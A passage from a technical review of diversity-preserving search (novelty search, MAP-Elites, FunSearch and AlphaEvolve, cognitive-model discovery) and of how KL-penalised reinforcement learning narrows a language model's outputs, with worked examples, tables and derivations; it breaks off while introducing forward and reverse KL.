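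The networks that novelty search found were small. In the medium maze, they had 24.6 connections on average, compared with 66.7 for the solutions from the distance reward. For the walking robot, the figures were 87.5 and 272.9. Lehman and Stanley read this as evidence that novelty search moves towards complexity more efficiently. The counts show that it solved the same task or got a better result with smaller networks, but they don't show that behaviour became steadily more complex.

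Later work suggests that growing networks are helpful but not essential. Gomes and colleagues also ran novelty search with an ordinary genetic algorithm on fixed-size networks with ten hidden neurons and 232 adjustable weights. When each method used its best mutation rate, the genetic algorithm solved mazes about as often as NEAT. However, the researchers had to choose a suitable network size beforehand, whereas NEAT finds one by itself.

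Whether the maze is enclosed seems to matter more. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive into empty space. Every slightly different direction then led to a new end point, which gave the search an endless supply of simple behaviours that were novel but required learning nothing about walls. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance reward solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that was not significant.

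### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search needs no gradient towards the goal, but someone still has to decide which differences count as novel. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the method's exploration and diversity therefore depend on that person's beliefs.

In Lehman and Stanley's own tests, novelty search seemed to work with quite different descriptions of behaviour. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gives 400 numbers per behaviour, and novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant loss of performance. They also tried a coarser description, dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as before (117,107 evaluations on average) but still worked far better than the distance reward.

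Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot on the right route could look the same as one in a dead end. If the archive already contained the robot in the dead end, the one on the right route no longer counted as new.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) made this idea more precise in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. They argued that a good description should treat two candidates as the same if their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness, and as different if those chances differ greatly.

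To test this, they used a 100 × 100 grid on which each candidate was a set of four points that started in one corner. The goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three didn't matter. When the description included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations. When it included only the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. Treating mirror-image positions as identical when they had the same prospects cut the average to 27,427.

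Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid along its other diagonal, which made the space of behaviours just as small but gave the starting corner and the goal the same description. Only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, so the size of the space did not explain the difference.

Lehman and Stanley had credited the success with 400-number descriptions to NEAT, which starts with small networks. Kistemaker and Whiteson offered another explanation. In the hard maze, a robot's positions during a run are closely correlated with its final position, so recording more of them adds little new information. In the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, a description with eight positions did worse than one with only the last. A third, star-shaped maze did not fit this pattern. Eight positions worked better there, perhaps because many robots took different routes but got stuck in the same narrow corridors.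 Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem.

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) describes an experiment in which a group of robots shared one charging station. It shows how a poor description can draw novelty search away from the task. Rewarding survival and energy also led to dead ends. In some runs, one robot stayed on the station until the end while the others ran out of power. In others, all the robots stood almost still, which saved energy and raised the score slightly but made them less likely to find the station. The reward-based search came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, and in another 10 it never scored much higher than the random networks it started with.

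Novelty search did well when it described each group by the number of survivors and their average energy. Adding the robots' average movement and their distance from the station made it significantly worse. The search could easily find new behaviors in which the robots moved around and died, and in almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived.

The search also found one successful strategy less often with two numbers than with four, because the shorter description did not record speed. Robots using this strategy charged, moved a short distance away and waited nearly motionless until they needed power again. Gomes and colleagues considered it one of the most interesting strategies.

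Novelty search may have dead ends too. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) proposes the name "dissimila" for points with little capacity to evolve further, and suggests that they may act like local optima in ordinary search.

### Bringing part of the objective back

If a space of behaviours is too large, researchers can exclude the useless part. In minimal-criteria novelty search, a candidate must pass a basic test before its novelty counts, and otherwise it scores zero. Lehman and Stanley tried this in two maze tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than either pure novelty search or a fitness reward. But researchers have to choose the test. If no early candidate passes, the search is random, and if the test is too strict, most mutations fail it and those evaluations are wasted.

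The study of robot groups used a version that starts with no requirement and raises it gradually:

new threshold = old threshold + S · max(0, v − old threshold).

Here v is the median fitness of the current population, and S, which Gomes and colleagues set at 0.25, controls how fast the threshold rises. The threshold can never fall. If it is 20 and the median is 40, the next threshold is 25.

A simpler option is to add the two scores:

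score = (1 − w) · fitness + w · novelty,

with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Gomes and colleagues set w at 0.75. Both methods did significantly better than pure novelty search with the four-number description, and about equally well with the two-number one. They covered the same broad range of behaviours, but they spent more of their effort on groups that survived.

The rising threshold did less well in the six mazes. It outperformed pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but did worse in the highly deceptive ones. This makes sense because stepping stones in a deceptive maze have low fitness, so a threshold near the median will eventually exclude them.

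Two other mixtures solved the mazes most often. One weighted novelty and fitness equally, and the other treated them as separate objectives, so a candidate could survive by being strong on either. A weight of 75% on novelty brought little benefit over novelty alone, so the best mixture may depend on the task. The distance to the goal was useful information in these mazes, even though searching by distance alone did worse.

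### From mazes to explanations

None of these experiments searched for explanations of data, so what follows is an analogy. Take the machine that returned 1 for inputs of 1, 10 and 100, and suppose someone now tries 12 and gets 21. The rule "always 1" fits three of the four observations, and "reverse the digits" fits all four. A search that builds programs by small changes might have to go through two unfinished versions of digit reversal to get there:

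| Rule | 1 | 10 | 100 | 12 | Observations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Return the last digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Move the last digit to the front | 1 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 3 of 4 |
| Reverse the digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 4 of 4 |

The first step on this path lowers the score from three to one. A search that keeps only the best-fitting rules will discard "return the last digit" and stay with "always 1", just as the robot stays in its dead end. A generator that can write digit reversal in one step doesn't have to pass through lower-scoring rules, so the analogy is weaker for language models that propose whole programs than for algorithms that change one symbol at a time.

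If behaviour means the list of outputs, novelty search would reward "return the last digit" for being unlike "always 1". But it would also reward "always 2", "always 3" and so on without end, much like the robot that drives off into empty space. Lehman and Stanley had a similar worry about pattern classification, where no walls or laws of physics limit what a candidate can do, and thought novelty search might need artificial limits there.

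A minimal criterion could require each rule to fit at least one observation, which would exclude "always 2" and keep "return the last digit" as a stepping stone. Requiring two would exclude both. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search outperformed objective-based search when evolving programs for a maze and a simulated ant, so the method is not restricted to neural networks, but those programs controlled behaviour and did not explain observations.

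The analogy also covers only part of the problem. With the original three observations, "always 1" is already a global optimum, and the search fails only to find rival explanations. Lehman and Stanley's maze runs stopped when the first robot reached the goal, so they did not measure how many different solutions novelty search can find.

The charging experiment gives mixed evidence on this. The best groups from novelty search used the same few strategies as the best groups from the fitness reward, but novelty search found more variations on them, such as different energy levels at which a robot goes back to charge. For someone who wants rival explanations, these would be closer to one rule with different settings than to several rules. The archive can't serve as a list of rivals either, because novelty search adds candidates to it for being unusual, whether or not they are any good.

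## Keeping the best candidate of each kind: quality-diversity search

Because novelty search keeps candidates only for being unusual, its archive can fill up with explanations that don't fit the evidence. Gomes and colleagues added fitness to novelty, but Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) point out in *Quality Diversity* that such mixtures compare fitness globally, so the search concentrates on the region that scores best and neglects the others. In quality-diversity methods, a candidate competes only with others of its own kind, and the search returns the best one it has found of each kind.

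### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple method of this type called MAP-Elites. The user first chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed. The user then chooses descriptors, which are the properties that should vary, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. This produces a grid of cells, one of which might be for tall, light robots. The algorithm then works as follows:

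1. Start with an empty grid.
2. In the first rounds, generate random candidates. In every later round, pick an occupied cell at random, copy its candidate and mutate the copy.
3. Measure the new candidate's descriptors to find out which cell it belongs to.
4. Measure its performance.
5. If the cell is empty, store the new candidate there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever of the two performs better, and discard the other.
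6. When the budget runs out, return the whole grid.

Performance matters only in step 5. In step 2, every occupied cell is equally likely to supply the next parent.

The algorithm can't directly build a candidate for a chosen cell, because nobody knows in advance which cell a mutated design will land in. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such candidate can exist, as with a combination of height and weight that physics rules out, or because the search failed to find one, so an empty cell is not evidence that no explanation of that kind exists.

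### Rules sorted by number of operators

Suppose the candidates are rules for 20 observations, the score is the share of observations that a rule reproduces, and the only descriptor is the number of operators in the rule. A short run might look like this:

| Rule | Parent | Operators | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (random) | 1 | 0.90 | Stored |
| B | none (random) | 4 | 0.70 | Stored |
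| C | A | 2 | 0.50 | Stored |
| D | B | 4 | 0.60 | Discarded, because B scores higher |
| E | B | 3 | 0.85 | Stored |
| F | E | 4 | 0.95 | Replaces B |

A search that kept only the best rule would have discarded B as soon as it had A, losing the route to F. This search keeps B because it doesn't compare B with one-operator rules.

The route from B to F also passes through the cell for three operators. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell. Complexity-stratified decoding, the level-by-level prompting in HypoSpace, also gives each level its own attempts, but it doesn't mutate a stored rule from one level to produce a rule for another.

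Rule C shows that the best candidate of its kind may still be bad. Anyone who wants only exact explanations has to remove the inexact ones at the end.

A poor descriptor can also make the search discard good rivals. In the number machine, "always 1", "reverse the digits" and "divide the number by itself" all fit perfectly. The first has no operators and the others have one each, if reversal counts as an operator. With the number of operators as the descriptor, MAP-Elites would keep "always 1" and whichever of the other two it found first, because a new candidate must score higher than the stored one to replace it. If the descriptor were the output for an untried input of 0, MAP-Elites would keep all three, since they give 1, 0 and an undefined result.

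Novelty search with local competition, an earlier method by Lehman and Stanley, needs no grid. It scores each candidate on its novelty and on the share of its nearest neighbours that have lower fitness. If fitness is speed, a robot faster than 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours gets 0.75 on the second score, even if all 21 robots are slow. The search prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores.

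### A robot that adapts to damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully and colleagues (2014) used an archive of this kind to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. Before any damage, they ran MAP-Elites in simulation to build a map of about 13,000 ways to walk, sorted by the share of time each leg spent on the ground.

The damaged robot tries the gait with the best predicted performance. If that gait performs poorly, the algorithm lowers its estimates for that gait and for similar ones, so the next trial is likely to use a different kind of gait. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that the robot doesn't need to identify what is broken. The robot found a way to compensate in under two minutes, usually under 30 seconds, with fewer than 10 trials. A robotic arm did about as well.

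When Cully and colleagues ran the same kind of trial-and-error search directly on the controller's settings, without the map, it found no working controller. They attribute the difference mainly to the map reducing many settings to a few descriptors, so variety was not the map's only benefit. But a damaged robot still needs gaits that fail under different conditions, much as a scientist needs explanations that would not all be ruled out by the same observation.

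### Which differences help the search

Pugh and colleagues compared 15 search methods in three mazes, each with several routes to the goal. They wanted robots with many different driving styles. They defined a style by whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Their measure of success was

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₁₀₂₄,

where Qᵢ is the best fitness found in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. A robot that reached the goal in the easiest maze scored 1,000, so the maximum there was 1,024,000.

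In that maze, MAP-Elites usually scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 when it used driving style as its descriptor, but three of its 20 runs reached only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those runs found a robot for every driving style, filling every cell, but many of the robots were stuck at a local optimum, driving around inside the main dead end.

In the two harder mazes, all the methods that used only driving style were significantly worse at reaching the goal than ordinary search for fitness. A robot can show every pattern of directions without getting near the goal, so Pugh and colleagues call driving style an "unaligned" descriptor. A robot's final position is aligned, because a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually reach the goal. Every method that used final position, alone or with driving style, did significantly better than search for fitness. In the hardest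 maze, methods that used final position alone had higher QD-scores than those that used driving style alone, although the QD-score counted driving styles.

One method combined the two by rewarding new final positions, new driving styles and success relative to robots with a similar style. It was among the best in all three mazes.

By the same reasoning, the number of operators in a rule is an unaligned descriptor for explanations, since a search can fill every level of complexity with rules that fit badly. A list of which observations a rule reproduces would be better aligned, because a search that keeps finding new lists should eventually find one that includes every observation.

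### Islands and archives in program search

Language models can take over the mutation step when the candidates are programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which takes two programs from a database, puts them in a prompt in order of score, and asks the model for the next version. It then runs and scores the new program and stores it if it is valid. One program found this way constructs a cap set in eight dimensions, the largest then known, with 512 points and no three in a line.

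FunSearch divides its database into separately evolving populations called "islands". Periodically, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island. An island therefore offers less protection than a cell, because two islands can end up with the same idea, and if the best rule on one island scores 0.7 while the others have reached 0.9, the next restart may delete it. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when choosing programs for the prompt.

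Separate runs can also find the same kind of answer. The supplement to the FunSearch paper describes five runs on a related problem about "admissible sets", which mathematicians use to construct large cap sets. Three runs found a set of the maximum size, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present this as a strength because FunSearch exploited the problem's symmetry, which they then used to solve a larger case. The same result would be a serious bias for someone who wanted a representative range of sets.

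*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that edits whole files of code. Its database combines islands with an algorithm inspired by MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of properties that such a database can keep varied. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

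Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so the model proposes more varied programs when given them as examples.

### How much of the gain comes from diversity

The FunSearch team tested its design by removing one component at a time on a harder admissible-set problem, with five runs of each version:

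| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the initial prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No fixed program skeleton | 0 of 5 |

The skeleton is a ready-made program with one function left for the model to write. The skeleton and evolution made the largest difference to average scores, while the version with one island still found large sets. The evidence that islands help is weak. If they made no difference and two of those ten runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a 2 in 9 chance that both belonged to the complete system. The single island also kept some variety by sorting its programs into clusters, so the test didn't remove diversity completely.

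In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one of the FunSearch researchers describes FunSearch's creativity as "a product of hill climbing in the code space". *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) reports that long FunSearch runs gain little and that many short runs are far more useful. This may be because each run settles early on a few ideas and the islands don't provide enough new ones.

Two studies from 2026 cast more doubt on the value of elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones. The first method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. With a budget of $20 per problem,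 the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems and the second did so on six, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

How Gideoni and colleagues formulated a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, where lower is better, all three methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

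In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve, which has a MAP-Elites-style archive. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and the most common edit was to adjust a number. Each run had 100 iterations, but the chain from the first program to the best one was typically only four steps long for programming contests and six for mathematics. These results suggest that a database of many programs can contain few distinct ideas.

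Pelleriti and colleagues say most of the remaining effort went to dead branches, programs that contributed nothing to the final best one. That description is fair if the aim is one good program, but some of those branches might be worth keeping if the aim is a set of rivals. Gideoni and colleagues likewise compared only the best scores, so their results don't show whether an archive finds more kinds of solution.

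### Programs that explain how animals learn

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapts FunSearch to explain how humans, rats and fruit flies learn from reward. In these experiments, a subject chooses repeatedly between options whose rewards change over time. Each candidate program is a hypothesis about how the subject uses each reward to make its next choice.

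A common hypothesis is that the subject keeps a value for each option and moves it part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + α · (reward − old value).

The number α is the learning rate. If an option has a value of 50 and gives a reward of 80, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the value to 56. A subject who remembers only the last reward would raise it to 80, which is the same rule with α = 1. Another subject might partly ignore rewards and repeat recent choices out of habit. All these subjects might choose the same option next, so it takes many choices to tell them apart.

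A program receives the last choice, the last reward and its stored memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. FunSearch originally had no way to fit adjustable numbers such as α. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) credits Castro and colleagues with the idea of adding them and with a score based on likelihood. Likelihood is the probability that a program gives to the choices the subject made. If a program gives three of those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the likelihood is 0.18.

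For each of the three species, the programs FunSearch found predicted behaviour better than the best existing cognitive models. Castro and colleagues could also read the programs as hypotheses about learning, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

This success is evidence that program search can find good explanations, but it is weaker evidence of how many different ones it finds. Programs rarely tie exactly when behaviour is noisy, so a search by likelihood usually has a single winner, even if a program with a quite different mechanism scores almost as well. Castro and colleagues chose their final programs mostly for accuracy. The search also produced simpler, less accurate programs that researchers could examine, but FunSearch doesn't reserve a cell for each mechanism or level of complexity.

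A follow-up by several of the same researchers made simpler programs a deliberate part of the search. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, applied AlphaEvolve to five datasets from humans, rats, flies and monkeys. They first searched only for fit. The resulting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, which Castro's earlier programs had not managed, but they were long and repetitive. In a second stage, the search looked for the simplest program whose fit stayed above a fixed minimum. The researchers set three minimums and measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an estimate of the work a programmer needs to understand a program:

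| Minimum fit | Effort compared with the best-fitting program | Could the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | Often not completely |
| Medium | 14% | Yes, with moderate effort |
| Low | 9.8% | Yes, readily |

Of 58 evolved programs, 54 still fitted significantly better than the handmade models.

The set of programs included mechanisms that the researchers had not expected. In the human data, a new reward replaced the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drifted towards the average of recent rewards. This mechanism predicts that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, but that earlier rewards encourage them to switch, because those rewards have raised the values of the alternatives and no longer affect the value of the chosen option. The usual learning rule predicts that earlier rewards also encourage repetition. Kasenberg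 and colleagues went back to the data and found the switching pattern.

In two programs, the habit of repeating an option could drop to zero as soon as the person chose something else once, even after a long run of the same choice. The data also supported this mechanism. One program came from the search with the low minimum and the other from the search with the medium minimum, so a researcher who read only the best-fitting program could have missed the idea.

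This procedure keeps the simplest program at each level of fit, whereas MAP-Elites sorted by complexity keeps the best-fitting program at each level of complexity. The weakness of both is that two programs with similar fit and complexity compete even if their mechanisms differ. Kasenberg and colleagues ran every search three times, which gave other mechanisms more chances to appear. They then combined each dataset's main mechanisms into one program by hand. That works when several mechanisms operate together, like Chamberlin's three causes of the Great Lakes, but not when they are true rivals.

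A simpler approach is to ask for variety directly. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes GeCCo, which runs for ten rounds. In each round, it prompts a language model for three cognitive models that offer different explanations, fits them to data and reports the fit back. The variety then depends on the prompt, and HypoSpace showed that language models can quickly start to repeat themselves.

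### The cost of a map, and ways to reduce it

Every extra descriptor multiplies the number of cells. Pugh and colleagues had 1,024 cells because they divided each run into five parts. Ten parts would have given 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Recording whether a rule reproduces each of 20 observations also gives that many cells, 2²⁰. Most of these would hold rules that fail on many observations, and MAP-Elites would choose a parent from any one of them as often as from a cell with a good rule.

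Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. Dividing the space into a fixed number of irregular regions instead of a regular grid can limit the number of cells, but each region covers a wider range of behaviour as descriptors are added. Mouret and Clune also tried starting with large cells and splitting them later.

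Vassiliades and Mouret argue that the good candidates a search stores are likely to have much in common genetically, even when they behave differently. They therefore propose saving effort by concentrating the search on the part of the space where those candidates lie. In a search for explanations, this could miss a rival built on an entirely different principle, which might lie elsewhere.

Pugh and colleagues tested two changes to MAP-Elites. Choosing parents more often from less explored cells made no significant difference to progress through the two harder mazes when the descriptor was final position. Keeping a second candidate in each cell, even if it was worse than the first, significantly improved progress in both, perhaps because it preserved stepping stones that strict competition would have removed.

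They also suggest testing a descriptor before relying on it, by running novelty search with that descriptor alone and checking whether it beats an ordinary search for fitness. If it doesn't, the descriptor probably won't help the search get past dead ends, even if it describes a kind of variety that people want.

A neural network can also learn the descriptors by compressing recordings of behaviour into a few numbers that serve as the axes of the map. Nobody has to name the axes in advance, but someone still has to decide what to record. A network trained on the text of the explanations may learn to separate them by wording, so training it on their predictions for untried inputs gives it a better chance of separating explanations that an experiment could distinguish.

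## A model rewarded for writing 1 or 2: when the best policy is already collapsed

Novelty search and quality-diversity archives treat narrowing as a failure of search, so they change where to search or which candidates to keep. In their paper on KL penalties, GX-Chen and colleagues instead work out which policy scores highest under the usual training objective, then check whether that policy is varied. Often it isn't, and then even a perfect search would end with one answer.

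### The best policy under a KL penalty

Written out over candidates y, the objective with its KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)],

where R(y) is the reward of y. Since R(y) equals β · log exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))].

The values of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

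G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of G, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖G).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, when π = G, so J is highest there. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves the policy towards G, the target distribution.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels out when two candidates are compared:

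log [G(y₁) / G(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β.

So under the best policy, how much more likely one answer is than another depends only on how much more likely it was under the reference model and on the difference in reward divided by β.

### When one answer scores slightly higher

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the better answer ends up e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

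Two explanations of noisy data, such as programs that predict how animals learn, rarely fit exactly equally well, so one that fits very slightly worse would disappear from the model's output.

Whether that is too harsh depends on what the reward measures. The formula for G has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). If the reward is the logarithm of a program's likelihood and β is 1, the best policy proposes each program with exactly its posterior probability. With β = 0.001, the best policy is instead the posterior that would result if every observation had occurred 1,000 times.

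When the less rewarding answer is also the more familiar one, β decides which of them wins. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two groups of answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and their log-probabilities under the reference model are about −4.05 and −5.95. The reference model therefore makes the lower-scoring answer e^1.90 ≈ 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely under the best policy when

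(1.0 − 0.75) / β = 1.90, so β ≈ 0.132.

| β | Probability of the better answer ÷ probability of the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

In the simulation, the trained policy switched from one answer to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. Each answer keeps at least a fifth of their combined probability only in a narrow range of β, from about 0.08 to 0.49, and a large β also leaves more probability on bad answers. A third good answer would usually need a different β, so tuning β is not a general way to keep several explanations.

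### When all correct answers score the same

With a verifiable reward, two correct answers usually get the same score. The ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is then the same as in the reference model, whatever β is.

For the number machine, suppose the reference model proposes the three rules that fit with the made-up probabilities in the second column:

| Rule | Reference model | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.001 |
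|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 20% | 63% | 95.2% |
| Divide the number by itself | 1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Reverse the digits | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| All rules that don't fit | 78.99% | 33.7% | almost 0% |

Digit reversal becomes about five times as likely in the last column, because the wrong rules are gone. But "always 1" is still 2,000 times as likely as digit reversal. Someone who reads 100 proposals from this perfectly trained model has about a 5% chance of seeing digit reversal.

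GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible answers. The reference model made one correct answer 15 times as likely as another with the same reward, and the trained policy ended with the same ratio. The policy started with equal probability on all 100 answers, so the objective moved it away from an even spread.

An entropy bonus does change the ratio. If the objective also includes η · H(π), the best policy is proportional to

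π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y)/(β+η)).

When η equals β, the first exponent is ½, so a ratio of 2,000 to 1 shrinks to about 45 to 1. But entropy doesn't depend on meaning, so a rule with many possible phrasings gains more from the bonus than a rule with only one. The bonus also doesn't fix the first problem, because small differences in reward still become enormous differences in probability when β + η is small.

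### What the penalty protects

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that the penalty prevents collapse because, under this same formula, every answer keeps some probability. But that probability can be tiny. In the paper's training settings, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the KL penalty and the entropy bonus each have a coefficient of 0.01, so the formula divides any difference in reward by 0.02. If two answers start out equally likely and one has an average reward 1 lower, it ends up e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times less likely. The paper itself notes that the best policy concentrates on the top-scoring answers as the penalty approaches zero.

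*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, makes the weaker claim that the penalty limits the loss of entropy and so mitigates collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this some mathematical support for rewards of 0 or 1. Without a penalty, all policies that are always correct tie for the top score. Adding the penalty makes the best policy unique. As β shrinks towards zero, this policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the rest left in the same proportions. The last column of the table above is very close to a filtered model.

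The penalty can therefore protect variety that the reference model already had, at least if training reaches the best policy. It can't add any.

Dymetman also works out how weak the penalty has to be. If the reference model is right a fraction A of the time, the best policy is right a fraction μ of the time when

1/β = log [μ / (1 − μ)] + log [(1 − A) / A].

A model that starts at 10% correct reaches 90% at a β of about 0.23 and 99.9% at about 0.11. One that starts at 50% reaches 90% at a β of 0.45. By this calculation, a β of 0.001 is about a hundred times smaller than the value needed to get from 10% to 99.9%.

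### The 1-or-2 experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write it in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. The reward did not depend on randomness, so a model that always wrote 1 in the correct format would get the full reward.

The experiment used several values of β, from 0.001 to 0.03, and several random seeds. Most runs reached a reward close to 1. By the end of training, all but one of the standard runs produced only one of the two answers. In most of those, the answer was "1", which was already the more likely answer before training.

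The equal-reward result says that the best policy keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, but that ratio alone doesn't explain this collapse. If 80% of the untrained model's valid answers were 1, then 80% of the best policy's valid answers would be too. (The formula applies to whole texts, but it multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor, so the totals for 1 and 2 also keep their ratio.) The untrained model would have to write 1 almost every time for the best policy to look collapsed. Even then, the ratio wouldn't explain the runs that settled on 2.

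So training must have taken these runs past the best policy. This probably happens easily because the penalty is small. Suppose the reference model writes 1 and 2 equally often. A policy that always writes 1 then scores lower than an even split by β · log 2, which is 0.0007 when β is 0.001 and 0.02 when β is 0.03. Since rewards are 0 and 1, chance variation between batches could easily exceed a difference that small.

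Other work also points to the training process. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained the same Qwen model on problems with many correct solutions and measured how often two correct answers were of different kinds. That rate fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. They argue that concentration arises because an answer with an early lead gets sampled and rewarded more often, not because rewards of 0 or 1 favour it by themselves.

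### A policy that can't reach its target

The formula for the best policy assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Dymetman examines what happens when it can't, with an example small enough to calculate exactly.

The candidates are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the third symbol based only on the second, so it can't learn to write both 010 and 212 reliably, because they have the same middle symbol but need different endings.

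| β | Where the trained policy puts its probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread widely (about 19 sequences in all) |
| 0.2 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 together |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

Dymetman computed every training step from all 27 sequences, so too little exploration can't have caused the collapse. The proposed explanation is that a policy can easily memorise one correct sequence but can't reproduce the filtered model. As β shrinks, correctness outweighs everything else in the objective, and the most correct policies available concentrate on few sequences.

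This explains the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, but not the loss of two more. Each middle symbol can lead reliably to only one final symbol, so a handicapped policy that is always correct can cover at most three sequences. It can cover 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous symbol each time. That policy is as correct as one that always writes 000 and stays closer to the reference model, so it scores higher. The narrowing from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took.

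Dymetman found the same collapse even after making the policy able to represent the filtered model. When training started from the reference model with a small β, the early push towards correctness was so strong that the policy concentrated on one answer first. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers blame the collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence from π to a target p is not the same as the divergence from p to π:

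- reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = average of log π(y) − log p(y) over answers drawn from the policy
- forward KL: KL(p‖π) = average of log p(y) − log π(y) over answers drawn from the target

Reverse KL is large when the policy produces answers that the target makes very unlikely. It rises much less when the policy leaves out answers that the target includes, so people call it "mode-seeking". Forward KL is large when the policy leaves out such answers, so people call it "mass-covering".

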